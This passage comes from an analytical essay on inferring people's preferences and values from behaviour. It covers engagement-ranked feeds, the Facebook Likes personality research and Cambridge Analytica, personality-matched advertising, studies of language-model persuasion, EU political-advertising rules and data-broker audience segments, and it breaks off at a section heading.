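Purchase history is also least available for the decisions in which values probably matter most. Yankelovich and Meer arrange decisions on a spectrum of gravity. They advise companies to study habits and price sensitivity for toilet paper, and core values for medical treatment or a place to live. In one of their examples, retirement communities that charge an entry fee of $125,000 to more than $400,000 attract people who will live among strangers to avoid becoming a burden on their families. Most people have never chosen a retirement community before, so a company has no earlier choices of this kind from which to predict what they will do.

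Even a long purchase record may not show what someone values, since a household that buys mayonnaise only at a discount may be thrifty or poor. Economists call the preferences they infer from choices "revealed preferences" and those that people report "stated preferences". Using revealed preferences to measure what people want assumes that people choose what they want.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a party guest who has absentmindedly eaten almost a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, although the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been fine. The host can't tell from the amount eaten whether the guest would welcome a refill.

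Kleinberg and colleagues apply this idea to online feeds. In their model, a user has an impulsive side (system 1) and a reflective side (system 2), and the reflective side's preferences count as what the user really wants. Each item in the feed gives the reflective side an average value of v while it remains interested, and takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q. But the impulsive side moves straight on to the next item with probability p, whether or not the reflective side has had enough. If the user visits at all, then on average

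session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the time when the user wants to be there, and the second covers the time after that. A larger p therefore makes sessions longer but leaves the user worse off. If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective side decides not to visit. The table shows the results for v = 2 and W = 1.

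| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More lasting interest | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Some impulsive viewing | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Much impulsive viewing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Still more impulsive viewing | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that saw sessions grow from 10 items to about 20 could not tell whether it had doubled the benefit to its users or nearly eliminated it. If it kept increasing p, engagement would keep rising until the user suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". The platform in their model fails this way even though it is trying to help its users. A well-meaning outsider's browser extension would make the same mistake if it ranked posts by users' past activity.

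The model shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. It also assumes that the reflective side is right, though someone might reasonably reply that an evening of idle scrolling is sometimes just what they want. In one version of the model, making content more tempting also makes it more valuable, so users benefit up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms collect other data, even in small amounts, to find out which situation they are in.

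### Engagement and stated preference on Twitter

The most direct way to get such data is to ask users. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. At the time, Twitter's default ranking relied on predictions of whether a user would engage with a tweet, for example by replying to it or lingering on it. The researchers collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked how each tweet made the user feel and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

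| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The differences are in standard deviations, so 0.06 is tiny, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.03 between which timeline a tweet came from and whether the reader wanted it. Twitter's experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Engagement ranking therefore succeeded by revealed preference, but users reported that it was barely better than showing the newest tweets first, and worse for politics. The newest-first list was a demanding baseline, because users had deliberately chosen which accounts to follow.

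Milli and colleagues then simulated a third ranking of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement ranking, almost entirely because fewer came from the user's political opponents. They were also less hostile toward the user's own side, but about as hostile toward the other side. A person who values tolerance may still not want to see each tweet from an opponent, so asking about single tweets doesn't necessarily reveal a value that applies across situations.

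The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per user, half of which the engagement system had already selected. A platform with more tweets to choose from might find civil ones from opponents that users would welcome. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility toward opponents without giving users more tweets from their own side. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The study covered a single point in time, so it can't show whether the effects on users' feelings lasted.

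### Feeds ranked by stated values

Some researchers have asked people about their values and ranked posts to match. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that reorders a user's feed on X. Users choose from 78 values drawn from six existing lists, including Rokeach's. A language model labels each value as absent, weakly present or strongly present in each post. On a sample of posts, it agreed with human raters 81.2% of the time about whether a value was present. In an experiment with 257 people, those who could choose from all 78 values could express what they wanted more precisely than those limited to one of the original lists.

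A long list leaves open what should happen when values conflict. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, instead used a later version of Schwartz's circle with 19 values. A language model scores how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and each user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. The ranking score is the sum

score = Σ weight × strength, taken over the 19 values.

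If a user gives tradition a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.25, a post that expresses only security must express it four times as strongly to rank as high as a post that expresses only tradition.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a values questionnaire and then compared two unlabeled feeds made from their own X posts. One feed had X's usual order, and the other ranked posts by one of the person's most important values. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 89.7% when the value was caring but only 62.0% when it was freedom to determine one's own actions.

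In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed several. If people guess whenever they can't tell, the second figure means they truly recognized the feed on about 23% of trials. Recognition did not fall significantly further as people changed more sliders. The low rate is still a problem for ranking by a whole value system, because people who express several priorities often can't tell whether the system has followed them.

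The order of posts in the feeds that people designed was almost unrelated to X's order. For users who could adjust every slider, the average rank correlation was 0.06, which means the two feeds put a pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The correlation doesn't fully support that conclusion, because X had already chosen which posts were available to rank, and that choice may have reflected users' interests even if the order did not. Recognizing a feed also doesn't show that someone prefers it, and a short experiment can't show whether people would keep their settings.

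The slider settings also only partly matched the questionnaire. Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders, the average correlation between a person's settings and their questionnaire scores was 0.39. Some of the gap is probably measurement error, but people may also want different things from a feed than from life in general. Someone who puts security first may not want to read about crime all day, and sliders set from the questionnaire would not reflect that.

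## Facebook Likes, Cambridge Analytica and personality-matched messages

In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' experiments, people used sliders to tell the system which values they wanted to see in their feeds. Ten years earlier, researchers had shown that a computer could estimate someone's politics, religion and personality from the pages they had liked on Facebook, without asking them anything. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, soon tried to do the same for tens of millions of American voters, and the scandal that followed made psychographics famous.

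### From Likes to traits

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had taken personality tests through myPersonality, a Facebook application that Stillwell owned. The volunteers had also shared their Facebook profiles, including their Likes, which are clicks that show approval of a page about a band, a product or an idea. The average volunteer had 170 Likes, but half had 68 or fewer.

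The researchers put the Likes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 pages. A cell contained 1 if the person had Liked the page and 0 if not. Only about 0.3% of the cells contained a 1, so most pages said nothing about most people. The researchers therefore condensed the table with singular value decomposition, a method that finds sets of pages that the same people tend to Like. Each of these patterns is a component, and every page has a weight on it. A person's score on a component is

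score = Σ weight of the page on the component, taken over all the pages the person Liked.

Suppose two pages about hiking each have a weight of 0.7 on some component. Liking either page adds 0.7 to a person's score on that component. The model can then use what it learned from someone who Liked only the first page to make a prediction about someone who Liked only the second, even if the two have no Likes in common.

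The researchers kept the 100 strongest components and used them in an ordinary regression:

predicted age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀.

They predicted the personality scores in the same way, and used logistic regression for either-or attributes such as party. For a few attributes with data on only about a thousand people, they kept 30 components. They divided the sample into ten parts, fitted the model to nine and predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. The results are therefore free of the overfitting that inflated multiple correlations in the lifestyle studies of the 1970s.

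Many of the Likes that helped predict an attribute had no obvious connection with it. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of a high intelligence score. Fewer than 5% of the users labeled as gay had Liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular pages, such as one for Britney Spears, that each carried a little information. A person therefore could not have kept their orientation private just by avoiding explicitly gay pages.

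### What an accuracy of 85% means

The model's 85% figure for telling Democrats from Republicans is an area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the model ranks people. If someone picks one Democrat and one Republican at random, the model gives the Democrat the more Democratic score 85% of the time, while a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Telling which of two people is the Democrat is easier than judging one person alone. The researchers wrote that the model told Democrats from Republicans correctly in 85% of cases, and many people have misread this as meaning that it classified 85% of users correctly.

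If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and the groups are the same size, the share of people whom the best cutoff classifies correctly is

share correct = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Distinction | AUC | Approximate share classified correctly |
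|---|---|---|
| African American or white | 0.95 | 88% |
| Male or female | 0.93 | 85% |
| Gay or straight, men | 0.88 | 80% |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 | 77% |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | 74% |
| Gay or straight, women | 0.75 | 68% |
| Parents together or separated before the user was 21 | 0.60 | 57% |

A result of 77% for party is still impressive using only Likes, but the groups being compared are often unequal in size. In the sample, 4.3% of the men were gay by the researchers' definition. On the same bell-curve assumption, a cutoff that caught half the gay men in a group of 10,000 men would correctly flag 215 and wrongly flag about 460, so about two-thirds of the flagged men would be straight. The model's AUC would still be 0.88. Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions could threaten a person's well-being, freedom or even life, whether or not they were correct.

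The researchers reported correlations for attributes measured on a scale, the highest being 0.75 for age. Among the Big Five traits, the correlation was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and no higher than about 0.30 for the other three. Likes therefore accounted for 56% of the variance in age but only 18% in openness.

The researchers also compared the 0.43 correlation with the reliability of their openness test, which was 0.50, and concluded that Likes were roughly as informative as the test itself. This comparison makes the Likes look more informative than they were, because the test was short, with 20 items for all five traits, and not very stable. If its reliability was 0.50, the attenuation formula implies that the test correlated with people's true openness at √0.50, or 0.71, and the Likes at 0.43/0.71, or 0.61, which is fairly close to the figure for a weak test. For the other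 traits, the Likes' correlations were only about half the test's reliability.

### What Kogan's company collected and sold

In early 2014 SCL, a British consulting group whose main brand was Cambridge Analytica, was looking for personality data. Much of the public account of what followed comes from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University psychologist, who told a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018) that SCL first tried to acquire the myPersonality data. According to Kogan, Stillwell refused because he had told his users that the data was for academic work. Stillwell and Kosinski then offered to supply predictions, but SCL thought their $500,000 price unreasonable for models with no proven commercial use. The University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre, where both men worked, says in its *Statement on politics* that it never collaborated in any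 way with SCL, Cambridge Analytica or Kogan's company, which is consistent with Kogan's account if the talks came to nothing.

Kogan and a colleague, Joseph Chancellor, did the work themselves through a new company, Global Science Research (GSR). In the summer of 2014 the survey firm Qualtrics recruited between 200,000 and 300,000 Americans, at three to four dollars each, to answer questions about their personality and politics. The survey had them log in to Facebook through GSR's app, which collected their name, birth date, city, gender and Likes, and the same details for any friends whose privacy settings allowed it. Facebook then offered this access to app developers in general, and Kogan estimated that each participant brought in data on 200 to 300 other people.

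GSR used the participants' survey answers and Likes to build its models. It then applied the models to the Likes of the participants' friends, who had not taken the survey. SCL supplied voter records, and the two companies matched them to the Facebook profiles by name, date of birth and location. SCL ended up with voting records and predicted personalities for about 30 million American voters. It had paid about $800,000 for the participants, or less than three cents per voter, and later paid GSR another £230,000.

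Kogan told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2018) that the Psychometrics Centre was wrong to think its models were worth more than data. He said that someone competent in statistics could learn the necessary machine learning in a week. If he was right, the barrier to repeating the project was access to friends' data, which Facebook withdrew from existing apps in 2015.

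Accounts differ on how much of the raw data SCL received. Kogan said SCL got personality scores and demographic details, and later each person's Likes for about 500 pages that SCL had chosen, roughly 4% of the total. But Phillips, in *Opinion of the Commission*, the US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 ruling on Cambridge Analytica, found that GSR also handed over the Facebook data it had used to train the personality model. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not contest the case, so the Commission accepted the facts its own lawyers had alleged.

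### A correlation of 0.3

In March 2018 Kogan wrote to his colleagues that the predicted and measured scores correlated at about 0.3 for all five traits. In the email, which The Outline published in *Read the full Kogan email*, he also explained how GSR made its scores less accurate. A model with a correlation of 0.3 predicts that most people are near the average, which makes for a dull product, so GSR spread the scores out to look more realistic. Kogan said this made the errors larger than if GSR had assumed that everyone was average.

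The arithmetic supports him. Measure a trait so that its variance is 1. The expected squared error of each method is then as follows.

| Method | Formula | Expected squared error at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious predictions near the average | 1 − r² | 0.91 |
| Assume everyone is average | 1 | 1.00 |
| Predictions spread out like real scores | 2 − 2r | 1.40 |
| Scores drawn at random | 2 | 2.00 |

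Spread-out predictions beat the average only if the correlation exceeds 0.5, and even Kosinski and colleagues' best trait fell short of that.

Kogan went further and said that the scores could realistically only have hurt a campaign. That doesn't follow. Spreading the scores out doesn't change people's order, so an advertiser looking for the most neurotic tenth of voters would have picked the same people. With a correlation of 0.3, about 60% of the people the model places in the upper half of a trait belong there, which can still help an advertiser, as it did in the example of the 200 shoppers.

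Kogan also said that the scores were right about all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong about all five for about 6%. He did not define "right" in his evidence, but the numbers roughly fit a test that divides each trait into low, middle and high thirds. If the model chose the correct third 40% of the time, and its errors on different traits were independent, it would get all five right for 1% of people and all five wrong for 8%. Random guessing would give 0.4% and 13%. The model was poor but better than chance, although the ratio of six to one makes it sound worse than chance.

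Kogan also had a motive to make his work sound useless, as Matthew Hindman pointed out in The Conversation's *How Cambridge Analytica's Facebook targeting model really worked*. Cambridge Analytica had the same motive, and MIT Technology Review reported that the company was by then saying its results had been barely better than random guessing. But if Kogan understated his accuracy, he probably didn't do so by much, because the figure of 0.3 agrees with independent research. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis in which the average correlation between traits and predictions from online traces ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. A second meta-analysis found an average of about 0.3.

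### Personality or demographics?

Hindman's main argument was that the scores may have had little to do with personality. Kogan had told him that the model, like that of Kosinski and colleagues, condensed the Likes into a smaller number of factors. These factors pick up anything that makes people Like different pages, including age, sex, race, region and education. A personality score is one of several outputs the model calculates from them. Cambridge Analytica could have used the same predictions to describe people as low in openness and high in neuroticism, or as older, less educated Republican men.

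The published figures are consistent with this. Likes predicted age with a correlation of 0.75 and most personality traits with correlations of 0.30 or less, so people the model singled out as conscientious may have stood out mainly because they were middle-aged. As with VALS, the test is how much Likes add to a prediction from age, sex and education, but Kosinski and colleagues' article doesn't make that comparison.

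Some evidence suggests that Likes contain information beyond demographics, at least about attributes other than personality. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) found that Likes and status updates accounted for between 6% and 16% more of the variance in the incomes of 2,623 Americans than a set of social and demographic variables did. Unlike personality, income directly affects what people can buy and do, and so perhaps what they Like. The result makes it less plausible that a model built from Likes recovers only demographics, but it doesn't show how much of a neuroticism score reflects neuroticism.

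The distinction hardly matters to a campaign that only wants to find likely supporters, but it matters a great deal when the campaign writes a frightening advertisement for voters it believes to be anxious, because the advertisement may not work on people who are merely old.

### What the Information Commissioner found

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), told Parliament in a letter that it had finished its three-year investigation. Its staff had gone through 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. The letter's second annex describes how SCL built its models, in much less dramatic terms than the company's advertising.

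SCL mostly used free software libraries with well-known algorithms, and the ICO saw no sign of proprietary technology. As data scientists ordinarily do, SCL tried several kinds of model on each set of data and kept whichever predicted best. The models had some success with the people whose data SCL had used to build them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else.

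The company's marketing promised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this was probably an exaggeration, and listed some of the data it found evidence of from September 2015:

| Data | Items per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
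| Facebook Likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Psychographic inventories | 10 | 30 million |

The ICO did not have a complete list, but even a person in all five of these sets would have had only about 4,130 items, nearly three quarters of them from a single supplier. The psychographic data, for which the company was famous, consisted of ten items on fewer than a fifth of the people in the voter files.

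Some SCL employees shared these doubts. In internal messages, they questioned how accurate or reliable the processing was and worried about the gap between that work and their leaders' public claims. Their doubts are probably better evidence than Kogan's, because the staff expressed them privately and, in at least some cases, before anyone had a reason to make excuses.

SCL combined GSR's data with its voter files, scored people for partisanship and other characteristics, and grouped similar voters as possible targets for advertising. The ICO could not establish whether any particular campaign had used any particular part of GSR's data. Kogan believed that Ted Cruz's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination had used his data and thought it unlikely that Donald Trump's had, though he had no direct knowledge of either. The ICO found that the data could not have played a part in the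 UK's 2016 referendum on EU membership, because the data SCL received was about American voters.

The company handled its data carelessly. Staff used several email accounts interchangeably, and some of the people involved kept data in personal Gmail accounts. In April 2017 Alexander Nix, then director of SCL Elections, certified to Facebook that SCL had permanently deleted everything it had received from GSR. Around the same time, employees were still running scripts to remove data from linked databases and backups, and they were unsure how well the deletion had worked. The company also planned to move its data abroad, out of the regulator's reach, but closed before it could do so.

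### Consent failed whether or not the predictions worked

Whether people had agreed to Cambridge Analytica's predictions about them does not depend on how accurate those predictions were, though the company's defenders often used the weakness of its models to play down the whole affair.

According to the Federal Trade Commission, half the survey participants at first refused to let GSR's app have their Facebook data. GSR and Cambridge Analytica then added a message promising that the app would not download "your name or any other identifiable information." But the app took each participant's Facebook user ID, a permanent number that leads directly to the person's profile. Kogan pointed out that the app's terms of service allowed GSR to sell the data or use it for any purpose. Those terms contradicted the promise, and the promise was what people saw when they decided whether to share their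 data.

The participants' friends never saw a request from GSR. By the Commission's count, the project took data from 250,000 to 270,000 participants and from 50 to 65 million of their friends, so friends made up more than 99% of the people it covered. Their only protection was a privacy setting that many of them probably did not know about.

The project would have violated these people's privacy just as much if Kogan's scores had been random numbers. An accurate score can also reveal something a person wanted to keep private, while an inaccurate one can lead a campaign, an employer or a lender to misjudge them. People cannot correct a score they don't know exists.

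Deleting the data is also not enough, because a model built from it keeps much of the information. Hindman compared this to shrinking a photograph and then deleting the original. The Commission's settlements with Kogan and Nix addressed this by requiring them to destroy both the data and the algorithms derived from it.

### Do personality-matched advertisements sell more?

Even a perfect personality score would help an advertiser only if people respond better to messages that suit their personality. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested this in three Facebook advertising campaigns that together reached more than 3.7 million people.

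Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes but not by their personality. The researchers used the myPersonality data to find ten Likes typical of introverts, such as the science-fiction series *Stargate*, and ten typical of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh." They then showed advertisements for a British beauty retailer to women with one of these Likes. Half the advertisements were designed and worded for introverts and half for extraverts, and each audience saw both kinds. A second campaign advertised a crossword app in the same way to people whose Likes suggested high or low openness. In both campaigns, the researchers guessed one trait from a single Like and did not estimate anyone's full profile.

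The table gives the purchases or app installations per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Audience | Matched advertisement | Mismatched advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted women (beauty products) | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted women (beauty products) | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| People low in openness (crossword app) | 956 | 415 |
| People high in openness (crossword app) | 478 | 537 |

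Across both audiences, women who saw a matched advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one, but this amounted to only about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women. A retailer can profit from such a small effect if its advertisements cost very little per person, and this campaign was profitable. But the result gives no reason to think that a matched message has much power over any one woman who sees it.

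The comparison with a mismatched advertisement also makes matching look more valuable than it is, because the practical alternative to matching is to show everyone the better of the two advertisements. If the audience were half introverts and half extraverts, matching would yield 15.1 purchases per 100,000 women, and showing everyone the introverts' advertisement would yield 13.6. The gain from knowing each woman's personality would then be 11% rather than 54%. That gain comes entirely from the extraverts, who made 14.4 purchases per 100,000 when shown their own advertisement and 11.4 when shown the introverts' one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

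For the crossword app, matching did worse than the best general message. The advertisement for people low in openness got more installations from both the low-openness and high-openness audiences. Showing it to everyone in an evenly divided audience would have yielded about 746 installations per 100,000 people, compared with 717 for matching. Matz and colleagues acknowledged that the effect on installations came mainly from people low in openness, and that the difference among people high in openness was not significant. The high-openness audience clicked more often on the advertisement meant for them but did not install the app more often.

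The third campaign did compare a tailored message with an ordinary one. The audience for a puzzle game was somewhat introverted on average, so the researchers tested the company's usual text, which promised "intense action," against one about winding down after a hard day. Installations rose from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached with the new text. Since everyone was in the same audience, the new text may have done better simply because it was better written. The researchers said further analyses in a supplement suggested this was not the whole explanation.

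### Who saw which advertisement?

A randomized experiment works because chance makes the groups alike before they see different messages. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that these campaigns did not assign people to messages at random. The researchers running the campaigns chose the audiences, but Facebook's software selected which members of an audience saw each advertisement, and such software tends to show ads to the people it predicts will respond.

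An invented example shows how large the problem could be. Suppose that two advertisements are equally persuasive, and that 100 in every 100,000 keen shoppers buy the product, compared with 5 in every 100,000 other women. If keen shoppers make up 11% of the women who see the first advertisement and only 3% of those who see the second, the first will produce 15.5 purchases per 100,000 viewers and the second 7.9. These rates are nearly the same as the result for introverts, but the difference between them involves no psychological effect.

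Two details in the published numbers support the objection. In the crossword campaign, the four combinations of audience and advertisement each reached between 8,926 and 29,277 people, a wider spread than random assignment to equal groups would produce. In the beauty campaign, matched and mismatched advertisements got clicks at the same rate, 0.33%. The difference in purchases arose only after the click, when 4.6% of clicks on matched advertisements led to a purchase, compared with 3.0% of clicks on mismatched ones. The matched message may have continued to influence women after they reached the shop's website, but it is at least as plausible that the two kinds of advertisement attracted clicks from different women.

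Matz and her co-authors replied in the same journal that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain their results. The crossed design partly supports them. If the software had found better customers for only one of the advertisements, that advertisement would have sold more in both audiences. To produce the beauty result, the software would have had to find better customers for the introverts' advertisement among introverts and for the extraverts' advertisement among extraverts. The effect also remained when the researchers controlled for age. But software that learns from early responses could still produce the crossed pattern, if a few sales to a certain kind of introvert led it to show the introverts' advertisement to similar women.

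The problem extends well beyond this study. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that advertising platforms deliver each advertisement to its own optimized mix of users, so even the platforms' own testing tools may compare different groups of people. An experimenter could avoid this by randomly assigning people to a message before the platform chooses whom to show it to, then counting purchases by everyone assigned, including those who never saw it. Without such a test, the campaigns are fair evidence that matched wording and Facebook's delivery together sold more than mismatched wording did, but they can't show how much of the difference came from the psychological matching.

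None of this evidence concerns votes. Fortune's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Quite What It Claimed to Be* (2018) concluded that it was still unclear whether the approach would work in an election, where each message competes with an enormous number of others. Kogan argued that Facebook's own advertising tools were far more effective than his scores for reaching people by personality. AdExchanger's *Kogan* reports that, after testifying to a US Senate subcommittee, he said "what they did was stupid" if the firm had wanted to show people advertisements based on their personalities.

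### What a profile adds to a language model's arguments

A campaign in 2016 had to write every version of an advertisement by hand, which limited it to a few broad types of voter. A language model can write a different argument for each person and hold a conversation with them. Researchers can randomly assign people to these conversations, which avoids the problem with Facebook's ad delivery.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate a set topic for a few minutes with either another person or the language model GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people without this information.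 Expressed another way, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64% of the time, excluding ties, though the uncertainty range was wide, at about 56% to 72%.

Without the personal facts, GPT-4's advantage over people was smaller and could have been due to chance. Testing whether personalization made the difference requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them, because a clear result in one condition and an unclear one in another do not show that the two conditions differ. A study of 900 people divided among twelve conditions is too small to measure that difference well. Human debaters showed no detectable benefit from having the same facts.

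Larger experiments have directly compared tailored and untailored messages. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people. Messages tailored to people's demographic and political details shifted opinions by 4.8 percentage points on average, and messages written without those details shifted them by 6.2. The difference could be due to chance, so it does not establish that tailoring makes messages less persuasive. But the untailored messages were already persuasive, and any benefit from tailoring was probably small.

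*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models in conversations with 76,977 people about 707 political issues, a sample large enough to detect effects that earlier studies would have missed. Giving a model information about the person increased its effect by about 0.4 of a point on a 100-point scale of agreement. Other changes mattered far more, with additional training for persuasion making models up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions up to 27%. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims, and the models that did this most successfully also made more false ones.

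The small figure for personalization measures what a profile adds when the person is already talking to a chatbot. Even without a profile, the chatbot reads what the person types and replies to their particular objection, which a printed advertisement cannot do. A profile may add more to a single message that nobody can answer, although the 2024 study found no sign of this. The profiles given to the chatbot also contained mostly demographics and political views, so a detailed record of someone's values might do better.

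In these results, most of the persuasion has so far come from persuasive general arguments rather than from matching messages to each person's psychological profile. This contradicts the fear Cambridge Analytica inspired in 2018, that a campaign with the right profile could say exactly what would move each voter. Limits on profiling can protect people's privacy, but they are unlikely to make a persuasive chatbot much less persuasive.

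### The EU's rules on political advertising

The European Union's main response is Regulation 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which has applied in full since October 10, 2025. No one may use personal data to target political advertisements online, or to decide who sees them, unless the organization responsible collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising specifically. The regulation also bans such targeting when it uses profiling based on the special categories of data in EU privacy law, which include political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. Advertisers also may not target anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age.

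GSR's project would have failed all three. It took most of its data from participants' friends, relied on terms of service that permitted any use, and supplied scores that SCL combined with predictions of party support. The ban on special categories applies even if a voter consents.

Personality and general values are not on the list of special categories. A political party could therefore ask its supporters to take a personality test, get their explicit consent, and send them advertisements matched to their results, as long as the profile did not use or reveal anything on the list. This condition may be hard to meet, because a model built from Likes predicts party affiliation and religion better than it predicts personality.

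The rules also unintentionally led Google and Meta to stop carrying political advertising in the EU. The companies said that the requirements were unworkable or created too much legal uncertainty. Parties there have lost two of the largest channels for paid messages, including advertisements that use no profiling. The regulation covers messages that someone pays for or that form part of a political campaign, so it would probably not cover a general-purpose chatbot that argues with a user about immigration on nobody's behalf.

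## Audience segments sold by data brokers

The EU's rules on political advertising don't cover most of the trade in personal profiles, which serves ordinary commerce. Data brokers supply this trade by collecting information about people they have no direct dealings with and selling it. Cambridge Analytica bought much of its data on American voters from them. One of the brokers' main products is the audience segment, a list of people, households or devices under a label such as "Dog Owner" or "Financially Challenged." An advertiser pays to reach everyone on the list but usually can't see how the broker chose them.

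### From an area average to a household

The older method classifies people by where they live. In the 1970s the market research company Claritas launched PRIZM, the best-known of the geodemographic systems. It used census figures to sort American ZIP codes into 40 clusters with names such as "Blue Blood Estates." A company could look up which clusters its customers lived in and send catalogs to other ZIP codes in the same clusters. PRIZM required no questionnaire and could classify every address in the country.

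Such a system works to the extent that neighbors resemble one another. Differences between people have two parts:

total variance = variance between areas + variance within areas.

An area label can account only for the first part. Suppose that 10% of all households have trouble paying their bills, but 30% of those in one cluster do. A debt adviser who writes only to that cluster will reach three times as many struggling households per letter as one who writes to households at random. If a broker marks every household in the cluster as struggling, it will be wrong about 70% of them.

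A correlation between area averages can have the opposite sign from the correlation between individuals. In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson used the 1930 US census to compare illiteracy with foreign birth. The correlation across the 48 states was −0.53, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. But the correlation across individuals was +0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate. The results differed because immigrants tended to settle in states where most native-born people could read.

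The Markup's *From "Heavy Purchasers" of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023) describes a possible mistake of this kind. A reader, Paul Bowers, asked the grocery chain Food Lion for a copy of his data and found his household labeled "Tough Times." The label came from Mosaic, a segmentation system sold by the credit bureau Experian, which had described the segment in 2014 as older, lower-income singles, typically in inner-city apartments. Bowers was married and said the income figures were far too low. He suspected the company had judged him by his local Food Lion, which was in a low-income area.

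### Purchases, browsing and location

For its report *Data Brokers* (2014), the US Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies to explain their practices. The companies got most of their data from other brokers, but also drew on public records, shops, magazine publishers, warranty cards and websites where people register.

Some segments follow a simple rule. "Soccer Moms," for example, might include all women aged 21 to 45 who have children and have bought sporting goods in the past two years. For other segments, the broker builds a model. To create "Consumers Interested in Buying Camping Gear," for example, the broker works out what recent buyers of camping gear have in common and searches its database for similar people. The segment can therefore include people who have never shown any interest in camping. Advertisers see the same kind of label whether a segment is based on actual purchases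 or a model's predictions.

The FTC alleged that the broker Kochava used phones' location history to sort phone owners into segments, according to Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026).

To use a segment online, an advertiser has to recognize its members' devices. In an example from The Markup, someone opens a news article about depression. As the page loads, an advertising platform offers ad space on it and sends bidders the device's identifier and often its approximate location. Advertisers' software bids within milliseconds. If an agency working for a drug company finds the device in a depression segment, it may outbid everyone else.

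The label can therefore be wrong because the broker misjudged the person or because it attached the profile to someone else's device. If a profile is right with probability p, and the broker links it to the right device with probability m and otherwise to a random one, then

accuracy = m × p + (1 − m) × base rate.

If half of the profiles end up on the wrong device, their accuracy for a trait that half the population has falls from 90% to 70%. Comparing brokers may not expose such errors, because seven of the nine companies traded data with each other, and two that agree may have the same source.

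### Checking the labels against real people

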